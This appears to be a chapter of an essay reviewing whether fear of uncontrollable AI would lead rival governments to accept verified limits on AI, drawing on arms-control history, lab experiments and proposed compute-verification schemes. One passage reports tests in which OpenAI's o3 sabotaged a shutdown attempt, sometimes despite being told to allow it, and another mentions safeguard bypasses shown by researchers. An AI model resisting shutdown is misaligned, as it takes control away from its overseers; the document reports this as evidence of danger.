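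Finke mainly discusses when governments should relax limits on AI, and assumes that more frightened governments would care less about sovereignty and less about being able to verify that the conditions for relaxing the limits had been met. They would care most that the conditions accurately reflected the danger. For instance, they might prefer to wait until experts judged AI safe, even though that is harder to verify than whether a date has passed.

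This is plausible, but Finke also assumes that governments would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke's evidence is that leading figures in AI from the United States and China have signed a statement comparing the two dangers. The signatures show what these experts believe, but governments have often been slow to follow expert opinion.

Past governments also kept the right to leave arms control treaties, however much they feared the weapons. Several of the treaties that Finke surveys let a member leave if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences. A government that fears a common danger may accept inspections and still want the right to end them.

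### Why great powers put rivalry first

Nathan Sears, a political scientist, examined this broader pattern in his University of Toronto doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023). "Securitization" is when leaders persuade others that a danger is grave enough to justify emergency measures, and "macrosecuritization" is when they do so on behalf of a much larger group, such as humanity. Sears asks why great powers so often fail to treat threats to humanity this way, even when scientists have warned them clearly.

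He answers that success depends on agreement among the great powers, which rivalry makes harder to reach. Leaders who hear that a technology threatens everyone also hear that a rival might get it first, and they tend to act on the second warning. They then present the danger as a threat to their own nation, and the natural remedy for that is to build the technology sooner. This happened with the atomic bomb after 1946. Bessent's recent defence of the American lead in AI uses the same reasoning.

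Sears's explanation fits the treaties fairly well. Washington and Moscow reached agreements when they could see each other's violations or thought they were giving up little, and failed to when an agreement would have meant giving up an advantage or exposing a weakness. Governments had much more success protecting the ozone layer, because the chemicals that damaged it gave no army a significant advantage.

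Sears's argument risks being circular, because one can always infer afterwards that rivalry was weak where states cooperated and strong where they did not. It also concerns whether great powers act at all, rather than how much undetected cheating they would accept. But it suggests that a government's fear of losing control of AI may not stay separate from its fear of a rival. Officials might start by wanting verification against a common danger and end up asking only for inspections of the other side.

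### Laboratory games about catastrophe

Experimenters can change the size of a danger and keep everything else the same, which historians cannot do with the events of 1963. Manfred Milinski, Ralf Sommerfeld and colleagues varied the danger in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). They divided 180 students in Germany into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and everyone then saw the others' contributions, listed under assumed names.

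If a group collected €120 by the end, its members kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they risked losing all of it. A student who gave a fair share of €2 a round would keep €20 if the group succeeded. The researchers set the chance of loss at 90, 50 or 10 per cent, with ten groups at each level.

| Chance of losing the remaining money if the group fell short | Average earnings from giving nothing, if the group fell short | Average amount collected | Groups that reached €120 |
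|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €118 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €92 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €73 | 0 of 10 |

Students gave more when the danger was greater, so fear encouraged cooperation. But half the groups missed the target even when missing it was almost certain to cost them everything and everyone could see who was giving too little. Most of those groups came close, and each member could hope that somebody else would make up the difference.

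Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a different kind of uncertainty in *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). They put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each student ten chips worth 10 cents each and ten worth €1 each. Students could contribute any of their chips to avoid a shared loss, and each chip contributed also paid 5 cents to every member of the group. Before contributing, the students proposed a group target and announced how much they intended to give, but these promises were not binding.

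In one version, the students knew they would each lose €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips. Groups usually reached this danger point or came very close. They did about as well when they knew the danger point but not the size of the loss, which could be from €10 to €20. When the danger point itself could be between 100 and 200 chips, cooperation collapsed. Students still proposed ambitious targets, but they promised less than they proposed and gave less than they promised. On average, groups contributed fewer than 100 chips, too few to avoid the loss wherever the danger point lay.

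The incentives explain why. Suppose the danger point is known to be 150 and the other nine students have given 135 chips between them. The tenth can bring the total to exactly 150 by giving all ten cheap chips and five expensive ones. Keeping the five expensive chips would save the student €4.75, after subtracting the 5 cents each would have paid back, but would cost the student €15.

If the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by about one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to the student who gives the chip, or 20 cents including the direct payment. An expensive chip costs €1, so the student does better to keep it. But giving it is worth €2 to the ten students together, so they would all be better off if everyone gave all their chips. Each student's contribution had seemed essential when the danger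 point was known, but uncertainty about it put them back in a prisoner's dilemma.

These games are weak evidence about states. The students played for a few dozen euros, and a student who kept too much money gained no power over the others. The students did not have to answer to voters or generals, or deal with the same rivals for decades. Neither experiment included secret cheating or inspections, so the results show how danger affects people's willingness to make sacrifices, but not how much undetected cheating people would accept.

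But the uncertain danger point does resemble the AI problem, since nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it is dangerous. A laboratory considering a slightly larger run can tell itself that this one probably won't be dangerous. If it holds back, it gives up the whole benefit of the run for a small reduction in a risk that mostly falls on others.

A compute threshold gives governments a definite line, but it doesn't solve this problem. Slightly exceeding the threshold would not make disaster certain, so fear of catastrophe alone may not keep a government below it. The government would also have to fear how other states would react, and they can't react to a violation unless they find out about it. This is a reason to expect that even governments that sincerely fear losing control of AI would need verification to keep an agreement.

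In a further experiment in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied how uncertain the danger point was. The students cooperated much more often when the possible range was narrow than when it was wide, and the change between the two was fairly sharp. Better knowledge of what makes an AI system dangerous might therefore make an agreement easier to keep, even if inspectors became no better at catching cheats. But the students agreed on the range, while AI experts still disagree about whether a danger point exists.

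## Whether safety inspections can be kept apart from rivalry

A government that wants to inspect its rival's data centres because it fears losing control of AI will say much the same things as one that hopes to slow the rival down or learn its secrets, so the rival has to guess which one it is dealing with. Even if the rival rightly decides that the fear is genuine, the inspectors may learn things that would be useful in a war.

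### Accusations of bad faith

Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies, think Beijing's interest in AI arms control is tactical. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they write that China intends to cheat. They expect that American law would make American companies obey a treaty while the Communist Party made sure Chinese companies broke it. They add that China is behind in the most capable models and in the chips that run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up.

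As evidence, Dodge and Hochberg cite China's habit of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, and Soviet violations of arms control treaties. The trade record is a fair reason to doubt Chinese promises, but it is weak evidence about motives, because a government can cheat on trade and still fear uncontrollable AI. Versailles supports a different conclusion, since they acknowledge that the other powers knew about the German violations and lacked the will to respond. They cite no Chinese document or official to show that Beijing plans to cheat on an AI agreement.

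The point about China being behind is stronger, but it depends on the limit. Suppose American developers train models with 10²⁷ operations and Chinese developers with 10²⁶ (invented figures). A limit of 10²⁷ would hold the Americans where they are and let China catch up. A limit of 10²⁵ would stop both from training at their current scale, and the Americans would keep the better models they already had. Washington would learn more from which of these limits China preferred than from China's general support for arms control.

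Dodge and Hochberg also concede that the danger is real. They cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when the testers had told it to allow the shutdown. A footnote credits Claude, Anthropic's model, with writing most of the section that cites these tests. They want the United States to respond by denying chips, software and expertise to China and its allies, because they think only unilateral action can create "asymmetric advantage for Washington".

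Dong, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the opposite accusation, that American terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy". Dong says they shield chosen firms, control who may enter a market, and make export restrictions look respectable. Dong's example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 and at first offered only to selected institutions. Dong writes that access followed geopolitical camps more closely than safety records.

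Dong does not list the institutions or cite any document about how Anthropic chose them, and the choice could have an innocent explanation. Dodge and Hochberg report that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in the major operating systems and browsers. A company worried about misuse would want defenders to repair these before criminals could use the model. But it would still have to decide who counted as a defender, and a choice that favoured America's allies would be consistent with either concern about misuse or rivalry.

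Dodge and Hochberg's article gives a better example for Dong's argument than Dong does. They write that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled, supposedly because researchers at Amazon had shown that people could bypass the safeguards. So officials apparently used a trade restriction to deal with a safety problem. But Anthropic then withdrew the models from public release, which is an odd result if the aim was to protect American industry.

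Both accusers accept that AI is dangerous, but each sees that the other country would gain from the measures it favours and infers that this gain is their real purpose. The inference is weak because a sincere government might favour the same measures. A government may also have more than one purpose. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) finds that policymakers have usually pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together, as the Nixon administration did in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

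### Signs of real fear

A government's actions can reveal its motives only if an insincere government would be unlikely to do the same. Suppose Washington thinks there is an even chance that Beijing's fear is real. If a frightened Beijing would call for AI safety 90 per cent of the time, and one feigning fear for tactical reasons would do so 80 per cent of the time, the call should raise Washington's estimate only to 53 per cent. But an action that a frightened government would take 60 per cent of the time, and a tactical one 10 per cent, should raise the estimate from 50 to 86 per cent.

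A government's acceptance of the same inspections it demands of others might be such an act. But a government can propose strict inspections because it expects the other side to refuse. In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, the United States proposed unrestricted inspections that Nitze later said it did not want. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found that American officials had come to worry about exposing stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. Equal inspections can also reveal more about one side than the other, because a country with a free press and privately owned data centres has fewer secrets left for inspectors to find than one whose government conceals much of what it does.

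Refusing inspection can be just as misleading. Although Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, it obstructed the inspectors looking for weapons of mass destruction after the Gulf War of 1991, and American officials took this as a sign that it had something to hide. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The inspectors wanted to search his palaces and question the security office that had concealed the weapons programmes, which also guarded him. The CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams and was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The United States invaded in 2003, partly because it had misread his motive.

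A government could also slow its own laboratories, and a country that is behind loses less by doing so. Suppose the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning a race, the follower has a 20 per cent chance, and neither fears losing control of AI. If both stop, the leader gives up an 80 per cent chance of victory, while the follower gives up only a 20 per cent chance and escapes an 80 per cent chance of defeat. The follower therefore has good reason to propose a pause however safe it thinks AI is. Daley similarly argues that a country that is behind may welcome monitoring because early warning weakens the leader's advantage.

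If the follower stopped without asking the leader to stop too, that would be better evidence that it feared uncontrollable AI. But a Chinese laboratory that could not buy enough chips would also train fewer large models, whatever its government believed, and American export restrictions make such shortages more likely. A pause by the leader is harder to attribute to other causes, although a leader that is far ahead can pause briefly with little risk of losing its lead.

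Sharing safety methods has a good precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that both sides plainly benefited from preventing accidents, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets. Many AI safety methods, however, have other uses. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which also makes it perform better. A government might keep such a method to itself even if it feared uncontrollable AI, and a government without that fear could still share methods that its researchers had already published.

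A government that accepted inspections, proposed a pause and shared its methods would be more convincing than one that did only one of these, but perhaps not by much. If the acts were independent, and each were twice as likely from a frightened government as from a tactical one, together they would raise the probability that the government was frightened from 50 to 89 per cent. But a country that is far behind might do all three because it had little to lose, so the acts may not be independent. Once Washington had allowed for that explanation, the second and third acts would add little evidence of fear.

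### What inspectors learn by accident

Even if both governments are sincere and know it, inspectors who visit a military base to look for forbidden weapons will also learn details that could help an attacker, such as where the gates are. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and consider it the main reason arms control is rare.

In their model, one state may secretly build weapons and another wants to stop it. The inspected state must reveal enough for its rival to catch cheating reliably, but not so much that the rival would rather use the information to attack or outbuild it. Suppose, using invented figures, that deterring a violation requires at least a 60 per cent chance of catching it, but that any chance above 40 per cent requires access that would expose too many military secrets. No inspection scheme can then satisfy both states. If engineers find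 a less revealing way to inspect, so that too many secrets are exposed only above 70 per cent, any scheme with a 60 to 70 per cent chance of catching a violation will work.

Coe and Vaynman show that the two states in their model could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspectors could learn only whether the other side was complying. The states could then give inspectors enough access to catch every violation immediately, and both would save the cost of an arms race.

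Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in very different negotiations. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and France might then have stopped trusting British promises of protection. The great powers did manage to limit battleships, which spies could watch being built in open shipyards. In the 1980s, American negotiators rescued the INF Treaty partly by designing a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there.

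### Whether AI is too widely used to inspect

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied how easily an outsider can tell the military uses of 24 military technologies from their civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look reveals more about other military and economic activities when the technology is widely used.

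| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: agreements that states could monitor by satellite | Warships: agreements that relied on spies or restricted inspections |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear fuel production: agreements with intensive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, drones and cyber weapons: no agreements |

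Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of this table the "dead zone". The United States and the Soviet Union both recognised that an anti-satellite arms race could make war more likely, yet three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, so the Soviets wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon. Telling repair craft from weapons would have required inspections, and the Reagan administration reported to Congress in 1984 that the information inspections revealed could "create an unacceptable risk". This case is evidence against the idea that a shared danger is enough to make states open their facilities.

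Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, so they doubt that traditional arms control suits it. They suggest that states regulate how others use AI rather than what others build. But they concede that states could then respond only after the damage, which would be too late for a system that had escaped control.

The dead zone is a bigger problem for verification between rivals than for verification against a common danger, because the latter can apply the same limit to military and civilian AI. Inspectors then only need to tell a large training run from a small one. But the limit could not exempt the armed forces or the intelligence services, or a state would move its forbidden project there. Inspectors would therefore have to enter the data centres that hold the most secrets.

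To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, Daley writes, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From the answers, they could work out how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Even a series of brief reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

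Daley therefore wants inspections to be "filterable", meaning that the evidence of compliance must be separable from everything else and the inspected state must be able to check what inspectors have collected, kept and passed on. A promise not to look at the rest is not enough. Daley expects that without such a filter, a state that fears spying will allow less access, which will leave more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country will then use that doubt to demand more access, which will increase the fear of spying.

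### Where rivals could work together

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of safety research would let rivals work together without helping each other too much. They considered whether cooperation would make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or allow sabotage.

| Area | Example | Main worry | Difficulty for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Ways to prove how much computation a run used | A hidden flaw that lets one side fake compliance | Lower |
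| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Each state promotes standards that suit its own companies | Lower |
| Shared infrastructure | A joint computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build dangerous systems | Higher |
| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities | Testers reveal how to get more out of a model, or secrets about weapons and cyber defences | Higher |

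Verification can be kept apart from rivalry fairly well because it confirms what one side has already declared. A better way of counting operations does not make anybody's AI more capable, and inspectors do not need to learn anything new about the model. A tester looking for dangerous abilities, by contrast, tries to get the best performance out of a model, and the techniques for doing this are also useful to its developers. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers to many kinds of question, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

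Safety inspections can't always be kept apart from rivalry. Engineers who design checks for chips may need to know a lot about the other side's hardware, and a partner could hide a back door in the finished device. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such devices in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

They are ranking joint research, however, which is much less intrusive than inspection. American and Chinese engineers could build a measuring device together in Geneva without either country admitting inspectors. Daley cites a nuclear precedent in which a group of scientists from several countries spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the comprehensive test ban's verification system. AI developers will not wait that long, so Daley wants short rounds of joint testing that could begin unofficially.

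The ranking also applies to the talks between Washington and Beijing. Their new warning channel lacks a common definition of an incident. Defining one is in one of the easier areas, but the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects is in one of the harder ones, at least if it covers cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### Proving that a run stayed below a limit

Suppose a treaty limits training to 10²⁴ operations, and a developer wants to prove that a run used fewer without showing anyone the model, the data or the code. Baker and colleagues describe several of the necessary parts, and other researchers have since worked on them in more detail. Put together, they could work like this:

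1. Engineers from both states fit sealed devices called network taps to the cables that connect the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a design meant to produce evidence that the inspected side cannot alter.
2. During the run, the taps turn each stretch of traffic into a fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the traffic. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the traffic itself.
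3. The taps calculate each fingerprint partly from the one before, so that nobody can remove or change an entry without spoiling all the later ones. The inspectors receive the fingerprints and the developer keeps the data.
4. When the run is over, the developer declares what the chips were doing. The inspectors then choose some stretches at random, which the developer could not have predicted.
5. The developer loads the data for those stretches into a small, isolated data centre that both states have examined. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, make a jointly checked data centre of this kind central to one of their proposals.
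6. Computers there compare the data with the fingerprints, repeat the calculations and count the operations.
7. The inspectors learn only whether the declaration was accurate and the total was below the limit. Both sides then watch the computers erase the data.

The inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the run. If a developer has falsified 1 per cent of the stretches, checking 300 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. In a run of 10,000 stretches, that is 3 per cent of the work.

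Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually make repeating the calculations unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a developer could use one to prove that a run was below the limit. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes using repeated calculations and physical monitoring for now, and switching to zero-knowledge proofs only if they become practical.

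Nuclear scientists are trying to solve a similar problem. An inspector who measures a warhead's full radiation spectrum can confirm that it is real, but may also learn its design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) proposes a test that gives the inspector only a few counts, enough to accept or reject the warhead. The paper also cites related work at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, so researchers in both countries are working on inspections that reveal as little as possible.

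### What a determined state could still hide

As Baker and colleagues warned, many of these devices have yet to be built or tested against a determined cheat. Harack and colleagues think that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They based this on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites.

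Some developers might prefer security features inside the chips to network taps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that these features could in principle prove that a training run stayed below a threshold without revealing the model. But the current versions do not work across many chips, and the largest runs use hundreds or thousands.

Electricity meters alone may miss a large amount of hidden computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested power monitoring on one type of Nvidia chip, with an operator who was trying to deceive the inspectors. Using only power readings, the inspectors could miss hidden computation equal to at least 41 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. If they could also repeat the declared work under tight restrictions, this fell to about 6 per cent, which is still more than 400,000 chip-hours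 a month in a data centre with 10,000 chips.

The record also covers only the chips that carry the taps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders could find most secret data centres with the power of 10,000 or more H100s if nobody tried to conceal them, but could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state did try. Scher and colleagues were much more optimistic. They thought a cluster of 100,000, large enough to reach their treaty's limit within hours, would be easy to find. A developer could therefore prove that every declared run was legal while its government broke the treaty elsewhere.

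It is also unclear how much the filter would leak. Daley mentions a recent study that measured and reduced what inspectors learned in six limited verification tasks. He cautions that the study does not show a whole inspection system could keep secrets from a hostile state. The fingerprints in the example conceal the model, but inspectors could still tell from their timing when the laboratory was busy. Each state would also have to trust that the other's engineers had not tampered with the taps.

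### Whether greater fear makes states accept exposure

Governments that are frightened enough might accept inspections even if they cannot be made completely discreet. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that extreme threats can produce deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals.

Coe and Vaynman's model gives some support to this, since fear could help make an agreement possible in two ways. Fear makes cheating less tempting, as in the earlier models, so inspectors need less access to deter it. A frightened state also has more to lose if the agreement collapses, so it should be slower to abandon the agreement to exploit what its inspectors have learned.

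But the model also allows the inspecting state to use what it learns for sabotage or limited air strikes. A government deeply afraid of uncontrollable AI has more reason than most to attack a rival's data centre, and both *Superintelligence Strategy* and MIRI's draft treaty foresee such attacks. The inspected state knows this, and revealing details such as the location of cooling pipes becomes more dangerous as its rival's fear of AI grows.

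Suppose inspections would cut the chance of a catastrophe by five percentage points but expose secrets worth 60 to the inspected state (all figures are invented). If the state puts the harm from a catastrophe at 1,000, the inspections are worth 50 to it, and it refuses them. If it becomes more frightened and raises that figure to 2,000, they are worth 100, and it accepts. But suppose its rival has become more frightened too, and the inspections would add ten percentage points to the chance of an attack that would do 500 in harm. The state's expected loss from exposure rises by 50 to 110, so it refuses again.

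The historical record is mixed. AMC Insights looked for a link between danger and verification in 31 arms control agreements and found an inconsistent one. It scored each agreement on features such as how much access inspectors had and whether they were independent. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest. Such change makes a rival's intentions less certain, and a state that had expected deception may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

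West Germany is a better example of a state accepting exposure out of fear. In 1967 its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage. But Vaynman and Volpe found that the officials also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb, because Moscow would then have less reason to attack. The inspectors would learn about the country's nuclear industry but little about the rest of its defences, whereas inspectors in a large AI data centre might learn much more.

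According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders became willing to accept inspections in the mid-1980s because they decided they had less to hide, not because they had become more afraid of nuclear war. On this account, the Politburo concluded that the army had been resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, and that foreign inspectors would embarrass the generals without changing the balance of power.
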